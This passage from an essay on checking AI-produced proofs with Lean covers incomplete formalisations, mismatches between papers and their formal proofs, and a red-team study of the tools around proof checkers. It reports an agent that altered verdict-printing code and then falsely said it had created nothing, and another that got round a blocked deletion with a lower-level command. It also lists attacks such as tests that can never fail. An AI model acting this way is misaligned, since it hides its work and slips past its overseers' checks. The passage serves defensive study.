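At a minute a line, reading 5,600 lines would take more than two working weeks, while con-leche checked the whole Riemann proof in minutes. A faster computer or a better checker would not shorten the reading, because the reading time depends on how many new definitions a claim needs, not on the length of its proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only two lines to state because it can draw on a library of checked definitions. Safety claims about a new laboratory machine or a power grid would start without such a library.

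Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no definition wrongly leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so broad that the list covers groups it shouldn't, because that would only make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on the list.

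The prover can help catch mistakes in definitions by proving facts that should follow from a correct definition. For example, mathematicians know that the smallest sporadic group has exactly 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. The user then has to read only the list of facts and the few definitions they depend on, though no such list can rule out every mistake.

Sometimes the Lean statement covers only part of what a paper claims. The Lean code for about 38 OpenAI papers leaves out the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove the whole of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself, but it seems to him that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalisations. A reader who knew only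 that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily believe that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked explanation

Even when the Lean statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof it is meant to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a written proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the proof relied on an incorrect factorisation, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without being asked, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

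An AI system that keeps revising its translation of a written argument until the Lean proof checker accepts it will naturally depart from that argument. If the argument has an error, the system can succeed only by doing so.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument. GPT-6 Astra Ultra took about three minutes to describe each mismatch, and the researchers then worked through both by hand. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem and don't claim that the paper's own proof is wrong. They say the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

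They also argue that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops. Some phrases contain ambiguities that only a hard calculation can resolve. For example, "the smallest solution of this equation" means something only if the equation has a solution, and no program can decide this for every equation in whole numbers. Like Rice's theorem on programs, this result concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that a typical paper is hard to translate, and writers can avoid such phrases.

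*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reports a similar audit of Anthropic's proof. One AI agent compared parts of the original papers with the Lean code, and a second agent checked its report. The final theorem is right, and the proof follows the broad classical strategy. Some intermediate results cover only the special case the proof needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences Asher examined was a mathematical error.

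These mismatches do no harm to someone who needs only the final theorem, since the certificate is the Lean proof and not the paper. They matter to a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the paper, because Lean may have checked only a weaker version. Similarly, if an AI system delivers a program, a proof that it is safe and an English explanation of why, the check covers only what the formal statement says. An engineer who later changes the program based on the explanation is relying on something that nobody has checked.

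### Attacks on the tools around the checker

Tobias Philipp tested where a dishonest prover could most easily get past the checks. In the project described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents wrote verified checkers, and other tools were supposed to stop those agents from cheating. Philipp first asked AI agents to deceive these tools, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. One agent had already changed the function that prints the verdict, but stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp then drew up a fixed list of attacks and ran each against the real tools.

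| Attack | Attempts | Successes before any fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Forged proof for a formula that has a solution | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in translating a program into solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Change to an approved specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

None of the 44 attacks on the proof checker and the translation check succeeded, but 14 of the 17 attacks on everything around them did. Five forged proofs are a small sample, but in a larger test the two SAT proof checkers also rejected all of the about 3,200 inputs they should have rejected.

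The tools around the checkers were ordinary code with ordinary flaws. One blocked changes to approved specifications made with an editor but not with some common shell commands. Another searched for skipped proofs but overlooked certain files. None checked for empty tests or for tests that compared a file with itself. In the attack on the verdict, the checker correctly rejected the forged proof, but no proof covered the code that printed the result, which had been altered to say that the forged proof was verified.

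Every attack on the list failed after Philipp's fixes, but Philipp wrote the fixes knowing what was on the list. Two new variants of the attack on the verdict got past the first fix before a broader one stopped them. The guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could switch them off. While tidying up after the tests, an agent that Philipp describes as cooperative tried to delete some leftover work, and a guard blocked it. The agent then tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system had to stop it.

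Users can close most of these gaps with ordinary security measures. If they keep the specification and the checker on a machine the prover can't write to, the prover can't edit either of them, rig the tests or change the printed verdict. In Necula and Lee's original scheme, the host accepted only a file from the producer and did everything else itself. The gaps appear when AI agents also write the checker, its tests and the tools that supervise the agents, as developers increasingly want.

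A specification can still be wrong after it is moved to a safe machine. Philipp's agents wrote a formal description of one of the languages that the program verifier Verus uses, and four of six independent reviews found serious faults in it. Each time, the agents' own validation tool had reported complete success. In the fourth review, a reviewer built a file that contained a false claim and still passed every check. Even published standards had errors, including a definition with a misplaced bracket. Most of the reviewing agents ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the description, so they may have missed some of the same errors. Philipp suggests using a second family of models.

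None of these measures would fix one weakness on Philipp's list, an incomplete specification. The theorem about the SAT proof checker is that if it accepts a proof, the formula has no solution. A checker could satisfy this theorem and still secretly copy its input to an outsider, or reject valid proofs whenever a hidden signal was present. Philipp didn't build either of these, but no proof check would catch them, because neither violates the specification. A person has to notice the missing requirement and add it, for example that the checker must be proved to accept every valid proof.

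On this evidence, keeping the existing verified kernels out of the prover's reach would improve security more than adding another, and so would better ways to write and test specifications. AI systems can do much of the testing by searching for outputs that satisfy a specification but are obviously bad, proving consequences that a person can recognise as right or wrong, and pointing out where the formal and English versions differ. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way of overseeing AI, suggests that they may not be able to do the rest, because knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human. Whether or not that is true, an untrusted system shouldn't have the final say on the specification for its own work, since it could choose one it already knows how to satisfy.
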